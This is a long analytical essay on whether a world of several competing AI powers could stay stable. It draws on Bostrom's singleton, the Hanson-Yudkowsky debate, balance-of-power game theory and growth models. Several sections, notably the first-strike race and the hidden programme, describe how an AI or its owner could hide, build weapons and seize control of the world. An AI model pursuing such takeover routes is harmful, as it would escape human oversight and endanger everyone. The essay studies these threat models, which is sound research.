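# Can a world of many competing AI powers last, and would it be worth having?

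## One power or many after advanced AI

Advanced artificial intelligence could leave the world under one ruling power or divided among several. A power is an actor at the top level of world order that no other actor can simply command. It could be a state, a company, a coalition, or an AI system acting for itself. Today's world has several powers, since the large states deter and trade with one another but none can command the others. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have argued since the 2000s over whether that arrangement would survive machines that do most intellectual work better than people, and whether anyone should want it to.

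### The singleton

The outcome in which one power rules is usually called a singleton, a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

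A singleton could take many forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody else could thwart. Bostrom also counts a universally adopted moral code, even with no ruler, if it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world. Such a code could spread to everyone if it required followers to favour one another. Once enough agents had adopted it and could check on one another, the holdouts would do better by joining. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might do no more than guarantee security, almost undetectably. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

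These cases share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each has a reason not to. Bostrom's examples include arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up the resources at stake. In his view, singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral", and a bad one would have no rival left to overtake it.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks this "more likely true than not". He points to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also argues that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make central control easier, though he notes that cryptography may make it harder. A breakthrough in AI, he adds, could give one agency a lead that it then uses to stop others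 catching up. The historical trend alone is thin evidence, since great powers have never yet put themselves under an authority they cannot defy. The hypothesis is also weaker than it sounds. It sets no date, so someone could accept Bostrom's odds and still expect centuries of division first. Its definition of a singleton is also broad enough that a peaceful federation would confirm it, as would a conquest.

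### A few powers or a vast population

The alternative is a multipolar world, in which there are two or more powers and none can dictate to the rest. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on a forum that has hosted much of this debate, defines it more loosely as a world that no single AI or agent takes over. Taken literally, that would include a world in which everyone had died, so the first definition is more useful.

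Even the narrower wording covers two very different worlds. In one, a handful of large powers know each other individually and can bargain, make threats or form a coalition against whichever is growing too strong. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suits this world because a single decision can change the outcome for everybody. In the other, millions or billions of competing AI systems copy themselves and design successors. Market economics and the theory of evolution are better suited to this world, because no single system matters much and the outcome depends on which kinds multiply.

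Arguments about one of these worlds do not automatically apply to the other. Five powers might keep a pact because each can watch the other four, but a pact among a billion self-copying agents would need something like a police force. The chapter on multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about the crowded world. If machines can replace people cheaply, regulation is light and property is secure, he expects wages to fall to about the price of the machine substitute and the income to go to the owners of capital. If each new mind can also live off a common pool, the population grows until resources limit it.

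A large power may contain a vast population of AI systems, and so may a singleton. A world is multipolar if it has several actors at the top, however many minds are beneath them.

### From a lead to domination

*Superintelligence* also supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Such a lead could end a multipolar world. The EA Forum's short encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what counts as decisive depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have dominated the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it. A state that could destroy all its rivals only by ruining itself does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

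History has no clean example of one power taking over the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group session on the book led by Katja Grace (2014), participants debated two candidates. The first was the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after the Second World War. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities before anyone else had the bomb. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The second candidate was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men who were greatly helped by disease, hostage-taking and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, joining the thread years later, replied that an AI would recruit human factions too,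 so the allies do not spoil the comparison. That seems right about the allies, but Spain gained an overseas empire, not control of the world.

A rough estimate in the same thread is that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought this threshold was too high, because a project would only need to overcome the armies that stand in its way, or steal faster than the world economy grows.

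The assumed starting budget, at least, is out of date. Frontier AI companies now deploy more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A project that starts with a hundred times as much money has to multiply it by only a hundredth as much to reach the same total.

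An intelligence explosion is the most discussed way to get a multiplication on that scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) credits the idea to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

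The mechanism they describe is a loop. AI systems take over research tasks and so enlarge the effective research workforce. The larger workforce builds better AI systems, and these enlarge it further. Whether the loop speeds up or peters out depends on a quantity they call *r*, the returns to research effort, which sets the growth of that workforce against the rising difficulty of finding new ideas:

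- if *r* is below 1, progress fades over time;
- if *r* equals 1, progress keeps its present pace;
- if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

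Several obstacles could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching that level. They report that in March 2026, by the AI company Anthropic's own measurement, AI was completing 1% of the company's research and development while people gave it only broad oversight, and that by August the figure had reached 26%. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether an explosion is possible.

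Faster AI progress could reduce the number of powers by widening the leader's advantage. If two rivals follow the same path and one is six months behind, it lacks six months of progress at today's pace. At ten times that pace, it lacks what would now take five years. This is why Ord expects AI that improves AI to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The arithmetic assumes that the laggard cannot copy or steal the leader's work, and a large lead in AI ability does not by itself give the leader military power. Ord's mathematics also rules out growth that heads for infinity at a finite date unless the time each round of AI improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If every round still includes a three-month training run, a rival six months behind is at most two rounds behind, however much each round gains.

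An intelligence explosion could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, and that actor could use it to form a singleton, but neither step is certain. If several powers go through the explosion at nearly the same time, perhaps none will get far enough ahead to gain such an advantage. A singleton could also form by treaty, without an intelligence explosion or conquest.

### The debate since 2008

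Much of the present disagreement goes back to an exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates it to late 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, with a live rematch in June 2011. ("Foom" was their word for a sudden runaway in an AI's ability.)

Hanson (2008) warned in *Total Tech Wars* that if each side expects the other to seek total victory, neither dares to cooperate, and the expectation comes true whatever the technology is like. Yudkowsky answered that this holds only for some technologies. Where progress is smooth, no participant can take everything, even if none of them share what they learn. Where progress is somewhat steep, one participant pulls ahead by compound growth unless they all share, so expectations do decide the outcome. Where progress comes in sudden jumps, as he thought it would with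 AI, a participant who has shared everything up to yesterday can make one more discovery today and have the option of taking over the world. He also insisted that an agent with good aims could have that option without killing, starving or ruling anybody.

Hanson found the proposed speed hardest to accept. As he understood Yudkowsky, an AI would go from far below human intelligence to far above it in less than a week, perhaps doubling its ability every hour. He objected that such rates far exceeded earlier growth, and that the argument required the process to take much less time than one team's lead over another and the time others need to react. The version that Chan and colleagues defend in 2026 takes months, so the objection to hourly doubling mostly doesn't apply to it. Comparing the length of the process with the length of the lead, as Hanson did, is still the right test, but when both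 are measured in months, the answer is much less obvious than either man made it sound.

The two also disagreed about what to hope for. Yudkowsky considered the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent" because agents would spend vast resources guarding against one another and racing to seize whatever was left. Hanson granted that people might well want a singleton if they could choose which sort they got, but he worried that creating one might require total war.

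More recently, researchers have turned to what a world of many powers would settle into. A series of workshops on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) began in 2025. One of the first keynote talks was about whether anyone can compete with agents that want to use every resource to replicate as fast as possible. The third workshop took place in Berkeley in May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, lists talks on military instability, bargaining at scale and how to pause AGI, under the general question of what "good stable states" people might hope to reach.

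### Whether it lasts and whether it is good

Evidence that a world of many AI powers would be stable is often no evidence that it would be good, and vice versa. Its stability depends on factors such as how fast a leader can pull ahead of the others, whether attack is easier than defence, and whether the weaker powers can combine. Its value depends on what each power does with its share, and on whether competition leaves the powers able to care about anything else.

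*Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson, gives an example of how a world of many powers could last and still be terrible for many of the minds in it. He imagined a septillion captive minds running on a star-powered computer. The computer's owner, a mind descended from a serial killer's, defends it against all rescuers. If every other power governed well and no power could break through another's defences, this division of power could last as long as the stars. The captives would be no better off, because the defences that keep the powers at peace would also keep the rescuers out.

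## What it means for a world of many powers to be stable

Yudkowsky's world of captive minds would last because no power could break through another's defences. Whether it is stable depends on the meaning of the word, because a world can be stable in one sense but not another. People who discuss a world of many powers use the word in at least seven ways. They may mean that humanity survives, that every power survives, that each power keeps its share of resources, or that the powers avoid major war. They may also mean that no power could gain by breaking the arrangement, that the arrangement recovers from shocks, or that the powers keep their current goals.

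### Seven tests

The political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964) note in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that the number of Italian city states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. The people of Italy survived the loss of most of their states, so human survival is too weak a test of whether a world of many powers can last. A world dictatorship would pass that test, and so would a world in which one AI power had conquered all the others and kept a few thousand people alive.

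Every power can survive even as resources move between them. France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine to Germany in 1871 and remained a great power. The division of resources can also survive a major war. China and the United States fought each other in Korea, and millions of people died, but the war ended in 1953 with the front line close to the prewar border.

A world can be at peace even when one power would gain by starting a war. Suppose a power finds a way to disable all its rivals' weapons overnight, but its leader refuses on principle to use it. Peace then depends on that leader's conscience, and a successor might decide differently. Game theorists would not call this peace an equilibrium, a situation in which no participant can gain by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs the same.

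An equilibrium depends on which powers exist and what weapons they have. Two powers may leave each other alone because each could retaliate after an attack, but a new sensor that finds every hidden submarine could remove that ability. Even an arrangement that recovered from such shocks might not preserve its founders' aims. Its members could adapt for a thousand years by handing more and more decisions to whichever AI systems compete best, and abandon all of those aims even though their borders never changed.

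Deutsch and Singer combined several of these tests. They defined stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics and most of its members, no nation becomes dominant, and no large-scale war occurs. A system can do well on one part of this definition and badly on another. The political scientist Jack Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts an average of one great-power war a decade over the past five centuries, though such wars have become less frequent. Yet no state came to dominate the great-power system in that time.

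### Survival and shares in a three-power world

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, distinguished two of the tests and examined what each requires. In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) named them system stability and resource stability. System stability means that no state faces a possible loss of sovereignty. *Balance of Power and System Stability*, a later article on simulating such systems over the internet, restates this as the condition that every state can guarantee its own continued existence. Resource stability means that the division of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others.

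The basic model makes a few strong assumptions. Several countries hold shares of a fixed stock of resources and can transfer any amount to one another. Any country or coalition with more than half of the stock can defeat the rest and take their resources without losing any of its own. Every government wants more resources but puts its country's survival first, so before joining an attack or an alliance, it works out what its partners could do to it afterwards.

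A winning coalition is one with more than half of the resources. A country is essential if at least one winning coalition would stop winning without it. In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, a country can secure its survival if and only if it is essential, so system stability requires every member to be essential.

Suppose that powers A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 of 100 units. None has a majority alone. A and B together have 75, A and C have 65, and B and C have 60, so every pair wins and all three powers are essential.

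If A and B threaten to destroy C and share its 25 units, only one division is acceptable to both. Whichever of them came out of the war with more than 50 units could conquer the other next, so A would have to gain 10 units and B 15, leaving each with exactly 50.

C can stop the attack by giving A 10 units at once:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| If A and B destroy C | 50 | 50 | 0 |
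| If C pays A instead | 50 | 35 | 15 |

A now has everything it would have gained from the war, so it has no reason to fight. B cannot undo the deal, because B and C together have only 50 units and need more than that to win. A cannot gain more either, because it would need a partner and no other power would help it past 50 units.

All three powers survive, so the starting division was system-stable. It was not resource-stable, because a threat moved 10 units from C to A. Other threats end in a similar way. Suppose B and C combine against A, as in the usual picture of balancing, where weaker powers combine to stop the strongest from dominating. A can escape with the smallest loss by giving B 15 units, which makes the holdings 25, 50 and 25. As long as all three powers hold less than half, some pair can make such a threat, so the division stops changing only when one of them holds exactly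 half.

The arithmetic also shows why being essential matters. A and C together held more than half, so C could bring A up to 50 and have something left. With four powers holding 42, 29, 17 and 12, the smallest can likewise give 8 units to the largest and survive with 4. If the others hold 30, 30 and 28, a power with 12 cannot save itself this way. Giving away everything would bring a power with 30 only to 42, and any two of the big three can win without it. The three can divide its holding among themselves and all still be essential in the three-power world that follows. So a power's safety depends on how the rest is divided among the others, as well as on its own size.

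These results fit the conclusion of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, that both sorts of stability are possible with any number of countries. System stability is easier to get because a threatened power can survive by giving up resources, as C did. Resource stability rules out such transfers. In a three-power world, a threatened power can save itself this way whenever no power holds half or more of the resources, whereas resource stability requires one power to hold exactly half.

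That resting point looks alarming, as one more unit would let A conquer both of the others. In the model this doesn't matter, because everybody measures resources perfectly and nobody grows. Real powers would have to estimate one another's strength, and with AI the estimates might be poor, since better software can get much more out of the same chips. A small error, or slightly faster growth by one power, could destroy a system that started from the model's safest division. Niou and colleagues warn, in the book's chapter on resource stability, that instability in the division of resources can upset systems and lead to conflict.

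The model also leaves out distance. *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1987) lets location affect how well each country can attack and defend, and finds that only particular countries can act as the balancer in a stable system. Its example of a balancer is Britain in the 18th and 19th centuries. A central country, such as Germany between 1871 and 1945, faced different strategic demands from countries at the edge.

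A more serious worry is that the original model uses cooperative game theory, which assumes that partners can rely on their agreements. A and B could plan to stop at 50 units each only because of that assumption. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, the same two researchers, Niou and Ordeshook, later built a model with no outside enforcement to study when a balance of power or a system of collective security protects every state.

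Without reliable promises, the three-power example can end differently. Suppose A and B destroy C but cannot bind themselves to an even division. A, with 40 units against B's 35, can then turn on B, so B refuses to join the attack. C refuses to join either power for the same reason, because it would be the weaker partner. No pair forms, and all three powers keep what they have. Khovanskaya, Egorov and Sonin (2010), in *A Model of Balance of Power When N>2*, build their theory on this principle: a coalition holds together because no smaller winning coalition inside it would. They find that binding agreements, even temporary ones, make a minimal coalition possible and a large one unstable. A technology for making trustworthy promises would therefore not always help keep the peace. If A and B could use it and C could not, it might help them divide C.

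### When the division matches the balance of power

In Niou and Ordeshook's basic model, a threatened country knows exactly how much it must give up. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, studied what happens when it has to guess. He was addressing an old dispute in international relations over when war is least likely. One school says it is when power is evenly balanced, because nobody dares to demand much, and the other says it is when one side is far stronger, because the weak give in. Powell noticed that a weaker state is readier to accept any particular demand but also faces larger demands, so the two effects compete.

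In his model, two states bargain over territory. The first state holds a share *q* and has a probability *p* of winning a war, in which the winner takes everything. Fighting also causes it a loss, *c*. If the state values every slice of territory equally, it prefers war to the present division when *p* − *c* is greater than *q*. At most one state can be dissatisfied in this sense at any time, because fighting is wasteful, so they cannot both expect to gain from it.

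If each state knew the other's cost of fighting, the satisfied state would offer the dissatisfied one just enough territory to make fighting pointless, and there would be no war. But a satisfied state that doesn't know its rival's cost doesn't know how much is enough. It can avoid war by offering a lot of territory, or it can offer less and risk war if the rival refuses. Often it does best by accepting some risk.

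Powell worked out the risk for a simple case, in which each state thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything between zero and the value of the whole territory. If *d* is the gap between *p* and *q*, the probability of war is *d* − *d*² until the gap reaches one half, and one quarter beyond that. A state with 40% of the territory and a 40% chance of winning has no gap, so the probability of war is zero. If its chance of winning rises to 60% and the border doesn't move, the probability becomes 16%. An even balance of power gives no protection when the territory is divided very unevenly. If a state has a 50% chance of winning and 10% of the territory, the gap is 0.4 and the probability of war is 24%.

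So war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the distribution of power, and both schools are wrong except in special cases. This result holds for any states that are neutral or averse to risk, and it does not depend on the exact beliefs in the example, although the ceiling of one quarter does. Powell thought it might also explain why historical studies had reached contradictory answers, because they had generally not controlled for how much each side already held. One study found that an even distribution of power was more stable in the nineteenth century and less stable in the twentieth.

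The finding suggests that a fixed division of resources among AI powers can cause war. Suppose two powers have equal shares and one makes a breakthrough that raises its chance of victory to 70%. If the shares stay equal, the probability of war in Powell's example rises from zero to 16%. To lower it again, the other power would have to give up part of its share, so the two could keep the peace only by sacrificing resource stability.

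This extends Powell's model and strains some of its assumptions. The model has only two states, their relative power stays fixed while they bargain, and it makes no difference which one attacks. It also assumes that gaining territory doesn't make a state stronger. That assumption fits AI powers badly, because they would bargain over computing power and energy, which are also sources of strength, so each concession could justify a larger demand.

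### How long is long enough

Calling an arrangement stable means little without specifying for how long. If a multipolar world has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an average yearly risk of collapse of about 1 in 1.4 million.

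The outlook changes if the risk falls over time, but it has to fall fast enough. The table compares a constant risk with two that decline from the same starting point:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Starts at 1% and halves after 100 years, then after another 200, then another 400, and so on | 50% | 9% | 0% |
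| Starts at 1% and halves every century | 37% | 13% | 13% |

(The risk in the middle row declines smoothly, so it is already below 1% for most of the first century. In the last row it drops at the end of each century.)

Whether a world of many powers lasts depends on the sum of its yearly risks of collapse over all future time. If the yearly risk halves every century and adds up to 1 over the first century, the second century adds a half, the third a quarter, and so on. The sum never passes 2, which leaves a chance of about *e*⁻², or 13%, of never collapsing. If each halving instead takes twice as long as the one before, every stage adds the same amount of risk, and the sum grows without limit. The world then almost certainly collapses eventually, even though it gets safer every year.

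Nobody has measured the yearly risk for a world of AI powers, so 1% is only an illustration, though not an unreasonably high one. Levy's average of one great-power war a decade would give about 1% a year if one such war in ten destroyed the system. The risk also depends on the number of powers. Five powers form ten pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a war that destroyed the system, the total risk would also be about 1% a year.

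AI could also make more happen in a year. Wars and shifts in power come largely from social processes and technological progress, and *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) points out that machines that think much faster than people would speed up both. If each year held ten years' worth of such events, a world that used to face a 1% risk each year would have about a 37% chance of lasting a decade. People who wanted to live out their natural lives in safety might then need institutions far more stable than any that exist now.

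### Whether AI could make institutions last

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly argues that once AI can do everything a person can do, at least as well and as cheaply, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The essay spends little time on whether people would build them.

An institution that lasted that long would have to keep a record of what its founders wanted. Written constitutions record too little to settle questions the founders never considered. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions, and the institution could store copies of it in many places. The chance that random damage alters most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows.

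The institution would also have to keep acting on those values. AI systems that learn from experience might change their goals. One remedy is to start a fresh copy of the original system for every important decision, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgment. The institution could also reset its working systems often, or take a majority vote among many copies with slightly different histories. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses less confidence in this step than in the others because it has no argument that rules out every source of drift.

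Finally, the institution must be safe from overthrow. The essay assumes here that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, so it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction, growing into rivals or escaping into space. The essay's most confident claim is that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it would face nothing new in that time if it were willing to halt all technological and social progress. Leaving aside encounters with alien civilisations, the essay also judges it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

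That assumption of dominance doesn't hold in a multipolar world, where by definition no power is dominant. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why governments have fallen: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion at home. AI might remove most of the last three within each power, though ageing may matter less than it seems. The essay cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer without it. Foreign intervention would remain a danger unless the world became highly unified, according to the essay. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because other states defeated it. The essay's argument therefore supports long-lived values inside each power much better than it supports long-lived peace between them.

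The essay describes two ways around this, both speculative. Powers that disagree could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, and give those systems the military means to enforce it. But if those systems could overrule every power, the result would look a lot like a singleton. Or independent groups could colonise space in different directions until coordination between them became permanently infeasible. The division of power would then last without anyone having to keep a treaty, though this wouldn't guarantee that all the groups survive.

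Either of these could keep a multipolar world from eventually ending, as it would under a constant yearly risk. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. That state could be a singleton or a division of power that nobody can overturn. Suppose that each year a multipolar world has a 1% chance of turning into a permanent singleton and a 0.5% chance of becoming permanently divided. It then has a one in three chance of ending up divided. On these assumptions, its long-run prospects depend on the ratio between the two yearly chances, so halving both would delay the outcome without changing the odds.

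### A working definition

A definition of stability has to say which of the seven tests a world must pass. One should be the survival of every power, because of the tests that a singleton created by conquest would fail, it is the least demanding. It is still stricter than requiring only that more than one power remain. A world that goes from six powers to five is still multipolar, but the Italian city states show how far such a decline can go. Resilience should also be required, because otherwise a peace that depends on one leader's conscience would count as stable.

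Resource stability and value stability are best treated as separate questions from whether a world is stable as a whole. Great-power systems have lasted through many wars, and in Powell's model a shift of resources may prevent a war. Values can disappear in a world that lasts, or persist in one that is about to collapse.

A multipolar world is stable over a given period if every power is likely to survive to the end of it and none is likely to become able to dictate to the rest, even when new technologies and new powers emerge and relative strength shifts suddenly.

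## The case that rivalry ends in a single power

A power could become able to dictate to the rest by launching a surprise attack or by outgrowing them. Fear that a rival is about to do either could also start a war that leaves the winner in control of everything.

### A race to strike first

In 2024 the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd described how rivalry could end in conquest even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. He expects the first AGIs to obey their owners rather than serve humanity as a whole, because obedience looks easier to build than good values, it lets developers correct their mistakes, and the people who run AI projects tend to like power. This premise is plausible. An obedient system might still warn its owner that a fight for total victory would end in disaster, which would restrain most owners but not one willing to accept the disaster.

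Herd then argues that nobody will stop the technology from spreading. To stop it, the first owner would need what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, a single step that prevents everyone else from building AGI. If AI improves over years instead of days, the first AGI will be too weak for anything dramatic, so it would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt might fail or set off a nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try. So more and more owners acquire systems that can improve themselves.

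Any of these owners could tell an AI to hide. The AI could build self-replicating factories underground or far from Earth, use them to become more intelligent, and design weapons until it found an attack that would work. But hiding gives an advantage only if the others hold back their own growth, or if a small attacker can defeat a much larger defender. A hidden programme that starts with a millionth of the world's industry needs 20 doublings to match it, and if everyone else's industry doubles at the same pace, the programme stays a millionth of the size.

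Herd thinks a small attacker could probably destroy its rivals, because setting off an explosion is easier than preventing one. If so, the rivals face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody attacked. Repetition often makes cooperation possible in such dilemmas because a victim can retaliate in the next round, but not if the first attack destroys it. It is disputed whether attack has such a large advantage over defense. Biological weapons are perhaps the clearest case for it, and other weapons may be quite different.

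The last step of the argument is that competition favours the most vicious owner. An owner who is willing to kill billions of people has more attacks to choose from than one who will strike only if almost nobody dies, and can therefore strike sooner.

Two of these steps seem to conflict. If the first to attack wins, the first owner of an AGI could have stopped the others from building theirs, and if that was too hard, a later attack should be too hard as well. Herd's argument can still hold if the ability to win by surprise comes late, when several owners already have systems of similar strength. If it comes early, the result is still a single power, but the winner would be whoever gained it first, who need not be the most vicious.

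The danger also grows with the number of owners. Suppose each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of attempting a takeover, and any attempt ends the divided world. The yearly risk is then 0.9% with nine owners, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, and 63% with 1,000 owners.

After discussing the argument with critics, Herd conceded that people might survive a world with a handful of superintelligent systems, each controlled by a government. He did not think this could last indefinitely unless the systems found ways to cooperate that nobody has yet thought of. The same arithmetic supports his doubt, since with nine owners, the chance of a takeover attempt within a century would be 59%. He hopes the first governments to have AGI will declare a moratorium on further development and enforce it with their own systems. That would put the world under something close to a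 single authority.

### What a head start is worth

A power that never attacks anyone could still become dominant if it grew enough. Ord's point that faster progress magnifies a fixed lead applies to overall strength too. The table shows what a three-month lead is worth when both powers grow at the same rate:

| Time for strength to double | Leader's strength relative to its rival's |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.19 times |
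| One month | 8 times |
| One week | About 8,000 times |

This advantage lasts only as long as the rapid growth does. If both powers reach the same technological ceiling, the laggard gets there three months after the leader and is then just as strong. The leader has to use its advantage before that happens, either to disarm its rival or to seize something the rival cannot later take back.

A lasting difference in growth rates doesn't have this limit. Suppose one power holds 40% of the world's resources and grows by 10% a year, while the others together grow by 5%. It passes half of the total after about nine years, 90% after 56 and 99% after 108. In Niou and Ordeshook's model, a power with more than half can defeat all the others combined, so the contest is over after about nine years. If the rates were 100% and 50% a year, the leader would pass half in about 17 months.

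The other powers would see this coming and might combine against the leader early enough to stop it. The calculation also assumes that the gap in growth rates persists, but it can close if the slower powers copy whatever makes the leader grow faster.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader's growth might also speed up because of its size. This is the main argument of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Today a country cannot turn extra output directly into extra workers. Once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work, a country can use extra output to build more of them, and these new workers produce still more output.

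In the article's simplest model, a country's output after *t* years is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose that one country starts with 60 units and the rest of the world, acting as a single economy, has 40. The two do not trade or share technology, and the leader's growth rate starts at 6% a year:

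| Years | Leader's output | Output of the rest | Leader's share | Time until the leader doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 8 years |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 3 years |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 10 months |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 4 months |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 1 month |

The rest of the world becomes insignificant next to the leader, even though it gets almost three times as rich. The formula gives infinite output two months after the last row, so something must limit growth before then. The leader outgrows the others only if growth can rise far enough above today's rates before reaching that limit. Forethought thinks output might eventually double in weeks, but notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. Past growth gives little support for the model either. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*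 puts growth in output per person at the technological frontier at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. The report still takes explosive growth seriously, because AI could change what drives growth.

Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States might get there alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American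 share would be about 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold, because it is already a quarter.

Even then, no country makes everything it needs. Companies in several countries carry out different steps in making advanced chips, and a leader that cut off trade would have to reinvent some of those steps. Forethought suggests that every country's output might fall to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged, and that the leader would recover quickly if growth was fast. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader's output fell from 60 units to 20 while the rest of the world's fell only from 40 to 27, the leader would lose its majority of world output.

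Forethought is most convinced by the objection that laggards can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, whereas others can study its products, hire its engineers or steal its files. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, built on training techniques that American companies had developed. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would make the most money by helping foreign factories, such as those in Germany, build better robots, but the robots would then be abroad. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A bloc of democracies might keep its technology from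 authoritarian rivals by extending today's export controls on AI chips, or a small group might stop the spread after seizing power in the leading country.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one participant argued that secrets will stop leaking once AI systems do the research, because no human would know the important ones and human spies could not join a company staffed by software. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But it would also have to build new industry. If software progress levelled off after a year and building that industry took ten more, its rivals would have most of that decade to catch up.

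There is some historical evidence for both sides. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century by adopting technology that already existed. But Mali fell further behind, with income per person going from about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 to about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*. Being able to copy technology is therefore not enough to catch up, but a leading AI power's most important rivals would be more like China than Mali.

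A bloc might also hesitate to outgrow others because doing so would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the bloc. Similarly, in the previous section's example, the weaker partner refuses to attack a third power unless it gets binding promises. Forethought answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to prevent such a split.

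A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have a vastly larger economy. Dividing the solar system in proportion to each country's output would not create a dominant power. But a country that produced 90% of world output because of a technological lead could take 90% of the new resources, and would keep them after others caught up in technology. Forethought leaves open whether the first to arrive could take everything.

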